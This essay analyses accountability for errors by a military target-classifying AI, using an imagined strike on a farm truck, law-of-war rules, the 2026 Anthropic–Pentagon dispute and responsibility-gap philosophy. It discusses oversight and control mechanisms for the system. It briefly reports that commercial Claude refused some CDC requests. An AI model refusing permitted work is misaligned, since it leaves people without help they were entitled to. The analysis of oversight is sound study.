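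Any way of deciding about the van will sometimes let an attacker through and sometimes kill an innocent driver. How much of each risk to accept is a question for doctrine, the rules of engagement, and people with legal and political responsibility. If each operator decided alone, similar vans would be treated differently depending on who was on shift. Santoro would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as strange outputs or drift from expected patterns, and step in when they find them.

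This argument is persuasive about consistency, because the sergeant should not be deciding for herself how many missed launchers a farmer's life is worth. But the dilemma about cues does not account for a cue that is regular and still missing from the model's data. The sergeant knows that it is harvest time, that the irrigation scheme has just delivered its pipes, and that yesterday's three supposed launchers were trucks. Santoro's conclusion is about operators who have no more information than the system, and that evening the sergeant had more. Designers could add what she knows to the next version, but only if someone passes it on and someone else uses it.

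Under this argument, engineers do not make the decision either. Commanders, ministers and lawyers set doctrine and rules of engagement. On Santoro's view, the office should apply a balance others have set, and would overstep if it accepted the 39 extra misses on its own authority.

A balance fixed in advance can also produce very different results from place to place. On the invented figures for a threshold of 0.6, about 15% of the marks are right where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, but fewer than 2% would be right where 1 in 1,000 is. Someone who approved the threshold for the first place has not clearly approved it for the second. Doctrine could set limits on the results in each district and let units choose among tested thresholds to stay within them.

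### When monitoring leads nowhere

In the truck case, the sergeant did what Santoro asks of operators. She noticed that the marks had gone wrong at harvest time and reported it twice, and nothing happened. Monitoring prevents harm only if a report leads to a decision by someone with the power to restrict or change the system. Santoro says operators should step in, but does not explain what they may do. The sergeant could have switched the function off, at least until her commander told her to switch it back on, but she had no power to get the fault fixed.

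An army could attach consequences to operators' reports without letting operators redesign anything. Suppose tests led the office to expect about 10 false alarms a month at each site. It could rule that 20 in any month automatically stops strikes based on the classifier's marks alone at that site until the office has investigated. If false alarms arrive independently, a site with a true average of 10 will reach 20 by chance in about 1 month in 290. Across forty sites, that means about one needless restriction every seven months, which seems tolerable. The sergeant's site, with 30, would almost certainly have triggered the rule before the strike, even if nobody at the office believed her explanation.

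The rule has to work site by site, because an average can hide a problem at one site. If one site has 30 false alarms and the other 39 have 10 each, the average is 10.5, and an office that watched only the average would see almost nothing wrong. Engineers are right that one site is a bad guide to all forty, but people in a farming district live with the false alarm rate at their own site.

### Who pays for the delay

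The engineers who decide when to correct a system seldom suffer from its errors. If the new version takes six weeks, the sergeant will have to judge about 40 more false alarms in the meantime, and one lapse could bring her before another inquiry. Nobody at the office is likely to be shot at or questioned over any of them. An engineer who releases a bad version has signed for it, but no one at the office is obviously responsible for harm the old version does during a long test. That gives cautious engineers a reason to keep testing. A contractor with a delivery date is tempted to cut testing short.

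The sergeant's position distorts her judgement too. She answers for her own false alarms but not for misses at the other 39 sites, so she has a strong reason to favour the retrained model. Letting whoever suffers most from an error decide on the correction would replace the office's bias with hers.

Santoro offers a better remedy, which is to hold engineers and procurement officers accountable by degrees, as armed forces already do with soldiers. An engineer who followed procedures in good faith would face milder consequences than one who cut corners or ignored a known way for the system to fail. The pipe truck fault was known after the sergeant's second report, so an engineer who read both reports and did nothing would face much harsher consequences than one who built the classifier carefully but didn't think of irrigation pipes.

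Existing American rules do not go that far. According to Harper, the Pentagon's new software instruction makes developers "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code they generate or modify with AI. This provision covers programmers who use AI tools to write software, but it does not make anyone at the office answer for a classifier's mistakes in the field or for leaving a report unread.

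Someone could be held responsible for the delay. When the sergeant reports a fault, the office could have a few days to accept the report, reject it with reasons or restrict the system's use. If a proper fix needs six weeks, a named engineer would have to certify that the current version is still fit for use in that district until then, and state the limits on its use. The office would keep control of the shared model, and the engineer who signed would have to explain the next truck incident to the inquiry alongside the sergeant.

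## The case for command authority, and its conflict with developers

Someone still has to decide whether the army should accept the retrained truck classifier, which misses more threats. People who want commanders to have final authority argue that this is a decision about the use of force, and that armed forces already have officers who make such decisions and answer for them.

### One person who decides

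Filler writes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that "responsibility follows authority." The 2026 chapter comes from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii. Filler's example is a US Navy captain who is asleep when someone's negligence causes her ship to collide with another. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, because she is responsible for the ship even when she is not on the bridge. In the same way, an officer who delegates the task of picking out vehicles to a classifier is still responsible for it.

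Filler fears that when no one person has this role, nobody will feel that they decided to kill the driver. Engineers and operators work on separate stages of a strike, such as collecting the data, scoring the image or passing on the recommendation, and each can feel like a technical contributor. If a commander must authorise the system's use, an inquiry can identify at least one person who made a decision.

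Another of Filler's examples resembles the truck case. An algorithm learns in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile and is then used in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary. Filler concludes that the person who relied on the machine's certificate without considering the surroundings has failed, and the machine has not. In the farming district, that description fits a commander who kept the classifier in use through the harvest at least as well as it fits the sergeant.

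But the captain has powers that the sergeant's commander lacks. She can drill her crew, rewrite their standing orders and remove an officer who keeps making the same mistake. The commander can tell the unit to ignore the classifier, but cannot teach the classifier to recognise pipes. If responsibility follows authority, the commander should answer for keeping the system in use and for the limits on that use, and responsibility for the system's parameters should fall to whoever controls them. Filler divides responsibility in much this way, making developers answerable for foreseeable design limits and biases, operators for their judgement in context, commanders for authorising use, and states for the legal framework.

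Cody Nichols would close the gap by giving commanders more power. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues that officers should treat AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, as subordinates. Because an agent, unlike a human subordinate, cannot answer for how it carries out an order, the commander has to hold all the authority and bear all the risk. Nichols wants the Pentagon to qualify agents on real missions, organise them under commanders and run them on models that units control. A unit with its own copy of a model's parameters might retrain it without asking a distant office.

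Nichols's experience of this comes from a hobby. Nichols has directed agents at home since 2023, and dozens of them now search for underpriced AI hardware. A mistake there costs some money. The experiment suggests that one person can direct many agents by telling them what to achieve, but it is poor evidence about forty commanders who each alter a model that helps choose targets. The engineers' objections to forty separate versions apply in full.

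Nichols is more convincing about why commanders need to know a system's particular weaknesses. In results published by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who knew only the first result would trust the model with far too much.

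### Whose priorities

Suppose the developer can retrain the classifier once every six weeks. The sergeant wants it to learn about pipe trucks, and a mountain unit wants it to recognise launchers under a new kind of netting. Each unit can describe its problem, and the office can estimate how many errors each fix would prevent. But they may all be unaware that the army plans to attack through the mountains next month. The commander who knows this should decide which unit waits.

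This argument supports a commander above both units. The sergeant's own commander wants the pipe truck fix for the same reasons she does, and has no more right than she does to impose it on the other thirty-nine units. An officer senior enough to command all forty will usually be at least as far from the farming district as the engineers are. So it makes sense to split the commanders' powers too. The local commander can restrict the classifier in the district tonight, and the senior commander can rank requests for retraining. Neither needs the power to release a version the engineering authority has not certified.

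### What the law holds commanders to account for

Supporters of command authority can also point out that the law already gives commanders special responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for certain crimes by forces under their control. The United States has not joined the court, but an American military commission applied a severe version of this doctrine to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945.

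Article 28 first requires that the commander's forces have committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction. The court tries only human beings, so a classifier cannot commit one. The sergeant could, but the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them, and she believed the truck was a launcher. A mistake of fact like hers excludes guilt if she therefore lacked the required intent. Without a crime by a subordinate, prosecutors cannot charge the commander under Article 28, however badly the commander handled the fault.

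Someone who thinks of AI systems as subordinates might still want to apply the rest of the article to them, so its other elements are worth testing.

The commander must have had effective control over the forces. International judges look for a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, and rank alone does not prove it. The sergeant's commander can prevent the classifier's errors from causing harm by switching it off or demanding a second source. But nobody can punish a classifier, and the commander does not control retraining, the nearest equivalent.

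Liability also requires that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. The sergeant's two reports would be good evidence of knowledge if the commander had seen them. If fault reports go only to the engineers, the commander, who is the only person able to restrict the system immediately, may never hear of the fault and can later use that as an excuse. An army can easily avoid this by copying every report to the commander.

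The commander must also have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power" to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution. Finally, the crimes must have resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. For a machine, prevention would mean restricting its use, repression could mean little more than taking it out of service, and referral would mean reporting the fault to the engineering authority.

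The words "within his or her power" limit what a commander is required to do. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because they found that the trial judges had made too little allowance for the difficulties of a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. By analogy, a commander who cannot retrain a classifier is not at fault for failing to retrain it, but may be at fault for leaving it switched on.

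This adapted version of Article 28 is quite sensible as a standard for military inquiries. But it isn't the law, and the Rome Statute forbids judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

A commander could still commit a crime directly. Under the invented figures for a threshold of 0.6, a commander who knew the classifier's record and ordered a strike on every mark would expect about 50 of a month's 59 strikes to hit trucks. Those strikes would be hard to call mistakes, and prosecutors could charge the commander with ordering them without using Article 28. The case would depend largely on how certain the commander was that civilians would die, because the court's judges have generally required something close to certainty.

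### Whether a known fault creates a duty to act

A commander who learns of a recurring fault does have a duty to act, but the duty comes from other rules. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including checking that a target is a military one. Before anyone had noticed the pipe trucks, a commander could perhaps defend a strike on a convincing mark. After two reports, the commander has a specific reason to doubt such marks, and a strike without a second look is much harder to justify. The commander must therefore restrict the classifier's use or have its marks verified, and withdraw it if neither is practical. This duty does not require the commander to get the classifier retrained.

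An officer who did nothing about the reports would be more likely to face discipline, or a charge such as dereliction of duty, than a war crimes charge, because failing to take a feasible precaution is not automatically a war crime. American military law punishes dereliction even when the officer was only negligent.

The US Department of Defense sets more specific duties in Directive 3000.09, whose testing rules provide much of the engineers' case. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. These duties apply to both the sergeant and her commander. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement over the use of force, and ensure that operators and commanders understand what a system can and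 cannot do in realistic conditions.

Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a specialised field, must also use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. If nobody tested the classifier on loaded farm trucks, relying on it at harvest time is arguably inconsistent with its testing. Pentagon policy would then require commanders to restrict its use, whether or not anyone had broken criminal law.

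Combatant commanders must also prevent some changes. If a short-staffed unit let the classifier's marks trigger strikes without the sergeant's decision, the weapon would be selecting its own targets. It would then need approval from senior officials, unless it fell under one of the directive's exemptions, such as certain defences against incoming attacks. The directive thus makes commanders responsible for keeping a system within its approved limits but gives them no power to retrain it.

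### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

So far the developer in the truck case has done whatever the army ordered. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, fought the AI company Anthropic over whether a supplier could limit how the armed forces used its model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed account of how the dispute began.

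American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

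That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

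Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also wrote that AI made things possible in surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that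 Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made a formal determination under a second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

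Because the department had relied on two laws, Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took the case about the second law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the determination while it considered the case.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The government's original risk assessment had relied on the claim that Anthropic had hidden access to its models after deployment, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that it had no such access.

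The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, upholding the label by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its information systems was a national security risk. The majority held that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential and had not punished Anthropic for its opinions on AI regulation. It also held that the President and the Secretary of War were responsible for balancing the competing risks.

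The exclusion upheld in September bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

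The two courts disagreed about how severely the department could treat a supplier that refused its terms, but not about whether it could buy elsewhere. Even the California court, which was much harsher on the government, said the department was free to choose any AI supplier it liked.

### Two limits with different justifications

Anthropic defended both restrictions partly by citing its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. That is a good argument for the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare. A developer that says its model is not reliable enough for a task acts much like an engineering authority that declines to certify a version. The department could respond by testing the model itself, as its directive requires for autonomous weapons, but it would be unwise to ignore the warning.

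The restriction on surveillance is more political. Legislators and courts should decide whether the law protects Americans enough from AI surveillance, and a developer's knowledge of its model settles only a small part of that question. Officials can fairly object that voters did not choose Amodei to answer it. Anthropic can fairly reply that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks wrong, and that it offered to help the department move away from its model.

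Commanders also have a practical complaint that such limits may prove unclear during an operation. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. But the D.C. Circuit's opinion, as Stanciuc describes it, mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. A commander needs to know before an operation starts what the supplier thinks it has agreed to.

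### Permitted use and retraining

The argument over "veto power" was about what the department could use Claude for. The power to change Claude was a separate matter, and the facts in the California order show how the two sides' powers differed.

| Power over Claude Gov | Who held it before the dispute |
|---|---|
| Setting the permitted uses | Both sides, by agreeing the terms |
| Enforcing those terms technically | Neither. Anthropic had no technical means, only the contract |
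| Seeing how people used it | The department. Anthropic had no direct view |
| Stopping its use | The department |
| Retraining the model | Anthropic |
| Reaching a version already in service | The government and the partners whose platforms carried it, not Anthropic |

If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the department could have used Claude Gov for more things, but the model would have made the same mistakes. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A contract clause permitting those requests would not have made the model answer them. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

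Anthropic could not have corrected a dangerous fault in the deployed version by itself either. It could train a better version, but it had no access to the one in service, so another party would have had to install the correction. The dispute over permitted uses did not affect this arrangement.

### New rules on command in 2026

Three American initiatives this year deal with command over military AI. As far as the published material shows, none settles who may order a model's retraining.

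The White House came closest in its June memorandum. Besides the rule against unapproved modifications, it tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives the government a veto over a supplier's changes but does not oblige the supplier to make changes a commander wants. The memorandum also does not specify whether a commander, an engineering office or a contracts official gives the approval. That could matter in an emergency, because a developer that discovered its classifier was marking ambulances as launchers would need to reach someone with the authority to let it switch that function off.

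Agencies may also customise AI systems, or develop their own, where commercial ones do not suit their security needs or missions, which would give them the technical means to make their own corrections. The memorandum directs officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Ending a contract is a strong threat, but it removes the supplier and the people who know how to fix the model. The passage that keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns privacy and civil liberties.

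According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Humans would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. The draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, responsible for matters such as joint training and doctrine.

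Hegseth announced a similar body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A command of this kind needs legislation, though the planners wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly. The reported plan contains no rule on who may change a model.

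Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". Directive 3000.09 already gives one combatant commander, the head of US Special Operations Command, the same duties as the service secretaries to design, test and monitor autonomous weapons, while other combatant commanders only use them. If the Autonomous Warfare Command gained the same status, a single senior officer could order a correction, pay for it and send the corrected system into battle. The commander's powers would then match the commander's responsibility. But an officer who needed the system next week would also be in charge of the people testing it, so the command would need testers whose careers did not depend on that officer.

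### Authority without the means to use it

An officer may have full formal authority over a system and still be unable to use that authority well. The sergeant's commander may not understand why the classifier fails, and the army's contract may not entitle anyone to the training data. If the law then treats the commander as the person in control, the commander has the problem the sergeant had.

Filler answers the first difficulty by demanding more of commanders. Before authorising a system, they should be able to explain when it is reliable, and know the limits of its training data and how it tends to fail. A commander who cannot do this has not earned the right to delegate lethal action to it. The standard is demanding but not absurd, because commanders don't need to write code. Officers already take legal advice about targets and still make the decision themselves. An engineer on the commander's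 staff could give similar advice about AI systems, provided that the developer tells the engineer what the tests covered. Without that information, honest commanders would have to refuse almost every commercial model under Filler's standard.

Annett and Giordano, who wrote *Losing the Loop*, would build command authority into the software. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, they argue that a human who approves only the final strike is involved too late, because software has already shaped the options. They want command authority to include setting a system's constraints, the checks on it and the conditions under which it changes mode.

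They describe the system's own activity as a spectrum, A(f), in which slow components represent lasting aims, such as the commander's intent, and fast ones represent reactions to events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component to suit the mission and the acceptable risk. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives the system's actual behaviour, S(f).

The piece does not explain how anyone would measure the "frequency" of a classifier's decisions, so this is closer to a metaphor than a design. Still, it usefully separates the power to constrain a model's output from the power to change the model. A commander who controls W can suppress launcher marks in the farming district or require a second source for them. The underlying model, A, still cannot distinguish a pipe from a missile, and improving it is still the developer's job. Commanders can reasonably expect to set such constraints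 themselves, within limits that engineers have tested.

Better training for commanders does not change the terms of a contract. If an army wants its commanders to be able to order corrections, its lawyers have to obtain that right before the system arrives. Besides settling access to the data, the contract could give the developer a deadline for answering fault reports and let the army rank its requests. Commercial models also vary a good deal in what customers can technically change.

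Without such terms, the army can threaten to stop using a developer's system, but doing so takes time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that when the Pentagon excluded the company, it also required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months. A commander in that position has a system that the army has decided to remove, no replacement yet and no power to correct it. The commander can decide only how far to rely on the system in the meantime, and an inquiry should ask the commander to explain that decision.

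## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

An inquiry into the truck strike could find that the sergeant, her commander, the office and the developer all acted reasonably, which would leave nobody to blame for the driver's death. Some philosophers expect AI to make this outcome common, because the people around a learning machine lack the control and knowledge that blame requires. If they are right, asking who deserves the blame for an error will often not help an army decide who should correct the system.

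### The programmer who loses control

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument starts from the premise that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control to choose freely between suitable alternatives.

For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions. The operator can control the machine because the manual describes what it will do in normal use. Anyone who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible for anything the machine does that the manual rules out. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

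Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. One example is a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted the wait. A proof that average waiting times will eventually reach an optimum would not help, because it guarantees nothing about a particular lift on a particular afternoon. The system also learns by trial and error, so it can improve only if its makers permit some errors.

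Matthias does not expect societies to give up such machines. Societies must therefore find a new way to deal with these harms, or blame people unjustly for things they could not control.

The truck classifier fits this account only in part. Its parameters stay fixed between releases, so the sergeant uses the same version at harvest that the office tested in spring, whereas the lift has no fixed version to test. An army that let forty classifiers keep learning in the field would be much closer to Matthias's problem, which gives engineers another reason to insist on configuration control. But a fixed neural network is still opaque, and its testers may never think to show it a truck loaded with pipes.

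### Sparrow's search for a culprit

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a harsher conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial in the pilot's place.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. And if the aircraft learns from experience, its choices will reflect things its programmers never saw. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

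A commander who orders an attack accepts the risk of error, as with long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for the weapons of 2007 but would fail for a machine that really chose its own targets, because the commander's orders would influence its choices without determining them.

The machine cannot be blamed either, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires the capacity to suffer. The army could scrap the aircraft, but nobody would consider that a punishment.

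Sparrow holds that armies may fight only in ways that leave someone responsible for the people they kill. Respect for their enemies requires this, and relatives of the dead are entitled to know who made the decision to kill and why. Accidents will sometimes leave nobody to blame, but a weapon that typically has this result is unethical to use. However, Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, writes that states have failed to agree either on a ban on fully autonomous weapons or on a convention regulating AI in weapons.

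The step about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which the machine could have chosen otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious". Besides, an officer who sends out an aircraft knowing that it may attack surrendering troops controls whether those troops face the risk, and people can be responsible for taking a risk without controlling how it turns out. But if the risk was small and worth taking, the officer did nothing wrong, and a responsibility gap remains when everyone was careful.

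The sergeant approves every strike, and Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the dilemma for now. But a version of the dilemma remains when the person approving relies heavily on a computer's account of the situation, as a fighter pilot does when the display has already sorted other aircraft into friend and foe. In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) describe a similar case, in which sensor drones mistake a convoy of refugees for a military target and the pilot attacks it. They argue that liability in such a team should depend on how the human and the machine interacted. For the sergeant, that would mean asking what her screen showed, how long she had to decide and whether she could have checked the truck another way.

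### Three errors and a right to correct

If the sergeant had the right to request corrections and to keep her unit's current version when she distrusted the new one, she would have some control over later errors but none over the error that prompted the correction. How much this would change her responsibility depends on when the strike happens.

On the first day of the harvest, nobody has yet seen the classifier mark a pipe truck as a target. The sergeant accepts a convincing mark, and the strike kills the driver. The sergeant's right to correct the classifier did not help her. Someone may have been careless earlier, such as a developer who knew the system was meant for farmland but collected no pictures of farm vehicles. If no one was careless, nobody deserves blame. The sergeant must still explain what she did, and the state may still have to pay.

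Matthias is right about this case, although the responsibility gap is no wider than if a soldier with binoculars had made the same mistake. Helping to train the classifier, as Wood wants handlers to do, might have helped her find the fault in time. A say in retraining after errors would have come too late.

In the original truck case, the error was repeated after a report had been ignored. The sergeant had reported the fault twice by the evening of the strike, so the office knew what it had not known on the first day. If it also had time to warn units or restrict the classifier, it had enough control as well. In that case, an engineer who read the reports and did nothing bears much of the blame, and so does the commander if copies had reached headquarters. Sparrow points out that a maker's warning passes responsibility to the people who use the system. An operator's report similarly passes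 some of it to the people who can fix the system.

The sergeant still bears some responsibility, because she knew the marks were unreliable and accepted one. Her share depends on whether she could have checked the truck or switched the classifier off without defying an order. This case has no responsibility gap, because several people knew enough and could have acted. A right to request a correction would not have saved the driver unless the office also had a duty to respond.

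**A repeated error after a declined fix.** The office retrains the classifier and offers the sergeant a version that recognises pipe trucks. She keeps the old one because she knows its habits, and a week later she accepts a false mark on another truck. She bears more responsibility here than in the other two cases because she knew about the fault and could have avoided it by taking the new version.

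There are exceptions. The office may not have told her what the new version fixed. She may have declined the new version because it missed more launchers, which could be a reasonable choice even though it ended badly. If the office only consulted her and then dropped the fix on her advice, the decision was the office's and she answers only for the advice.

The power to refuse a correction exposes an operator to blame she would otherwise escape, so she might reasonably prefer not to have that power.

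Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four gaps: culpability, or who deserves blame; moral accountability; public accountability; and active responsibility, the duty to prevent future harm. A right to correct a system mainly helps with active responsibility. It cannot make anyone culpable for an error that nobody could have foreseen, which helps explain why it does so little to settle who is responsible for a system's first error.

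### Gaps that institutions create

Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. People under stress are opaque too, and a system that logs the information it used may leave better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory. The log does not make anyone accountable, but it gives investigators the evidence they need to hold a commander to account.

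The claim about institutional choice is convincing for the ignored report, because the army had chosen to run an office that could leave reports unanswered. It is too strong for the first error, because a careful institution can still fail to think of pipe trucks. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer, Filler argues that leaders who order justified violence still carry a "moral remainder", and this idea is useful for the first error. A commander may have done nothing wrong and still owe it to the driver's family to face them.

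Wood closes the gap by making the handler responsible for whatever the system does. The handler must then answer for its errors, but whether the handler deserves blame still depends on control and knowledge. Handlers gain some of the knowledge by training with the system and some of the control through the power to halt a strike. A say in retraining also gives them control over repeated errors. Wood's reply therefore supports giving operators a say in retraining. Filler's reply doesn't require this, because an army could close the gap by making commanders set limits on a system and answer for those limits, regardless of who repairs the software.

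Matthias later came closer to the institutional view. The Irish Times (2023) reports that he now thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, likewise points out that companies make the choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. Giving the sergeant a say over her own unit's classifier would not affect those choices.

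### Meaningful human control

Diplomats have tried to prevent responsibility gaps by requiring humans to keep "meaningful" or "relevant" control over weapons. Marxsen notes that this idea still needs a more precise definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer one with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It got the pictures right but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The truck classifier has a similar fault. The army has reason to strike launchers and to spare farmers, but the software responds to long tubes. At harvest time it fails the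 tracking condition even though a human approves every strike.

The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may blame them for its effects. That person need not have had control at the moment of the harm. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer properly, but they are responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. Similarly, pilots should check before a flight that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot has checked properly and the aircraft still fails, responsibility may pass back to inspectors or designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible.

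Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account supports giving the sergeant access to test results and letting her refuse a system that fails her check. It does not require giving her a say in retraining, because a system can meet the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. But the condition does give the developer another reason to act on operators' reports.

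Tracing narrows the gap that Matthias describes because it includes choices people made months or years before the harm, but it cannot close the gap completely. If everyone made the proper checks and the pipe trucks still surprised them, tracing the strike back will lead only to people who were careful.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how a person can take responsibility for a process whose result they do not control, using the example of someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin and cannot blame the coin. Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* applies a similar idea to AI that helps governments decide whether to go to war. Under "proxy responsibility", one actor takes responsibility for decisions that another actor or a machine has made. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military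 Operations*, proposes both named accountability roles and audits with undisclosed tests, and finds that no single safeguard is enough.

Accepting responsibility in advance ensures that somebody has to answer for a harm, but it does not make that person deserve blame for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. Soldiers may also have little choice about accepting it. If the sergeant signs a form because her commander told her to, the army has someone to blame, but her signature does not make it fair to blame her.

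Her acceptance of responsibility would mean more if she knew the classifier's faults, could refuse to sign and had some influence over what she was answering for. This is probably the best argument from the debate about responsibility gaps for giving operators a say in corrections. But the army could instead ask the head of the engineering office, or a new oversight body, to accept responsibility. The argument would then no longer support giving operators a say, because whoever had accepted responsibility could already order a correction.

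### Errors of the whole system

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued that AI weapons do not create a new kind of accountability gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the sincere belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and Heller thinks AI weapons are a worry only if more such harms go unpunished with them than with human soldiers. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable. Bo also argues that comparing human errors with machine errors is misleading, because the two now arise together. People label the training data and choose what counts as a target, the software proposes targets, and its recommendations influence the next person's decision.

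Bo therefore treats a mistaken strike as an error of the whole system of people and machines. Some mistakes are "forced errors", which a human makes but earlier failures made inevitable. The sergeant's acceptance of the mark comes close to a forced error because it followed two ignored reports and weeks of work with a faulty classifier, but she could still have declined the mark.

Bo expects the law on war crimes to put more weight on failures to supervise and on risks that people knew they were taking. Fault reports would then matter a great deal, because they make a risk foreseeable to whoever reads them. Operators would also face more legal risk, since a person who can stop a system may commit a crime by failing to do so. Bo warns that courts may blame the nearest operator, a pattern researchers call the moral crumple zone.

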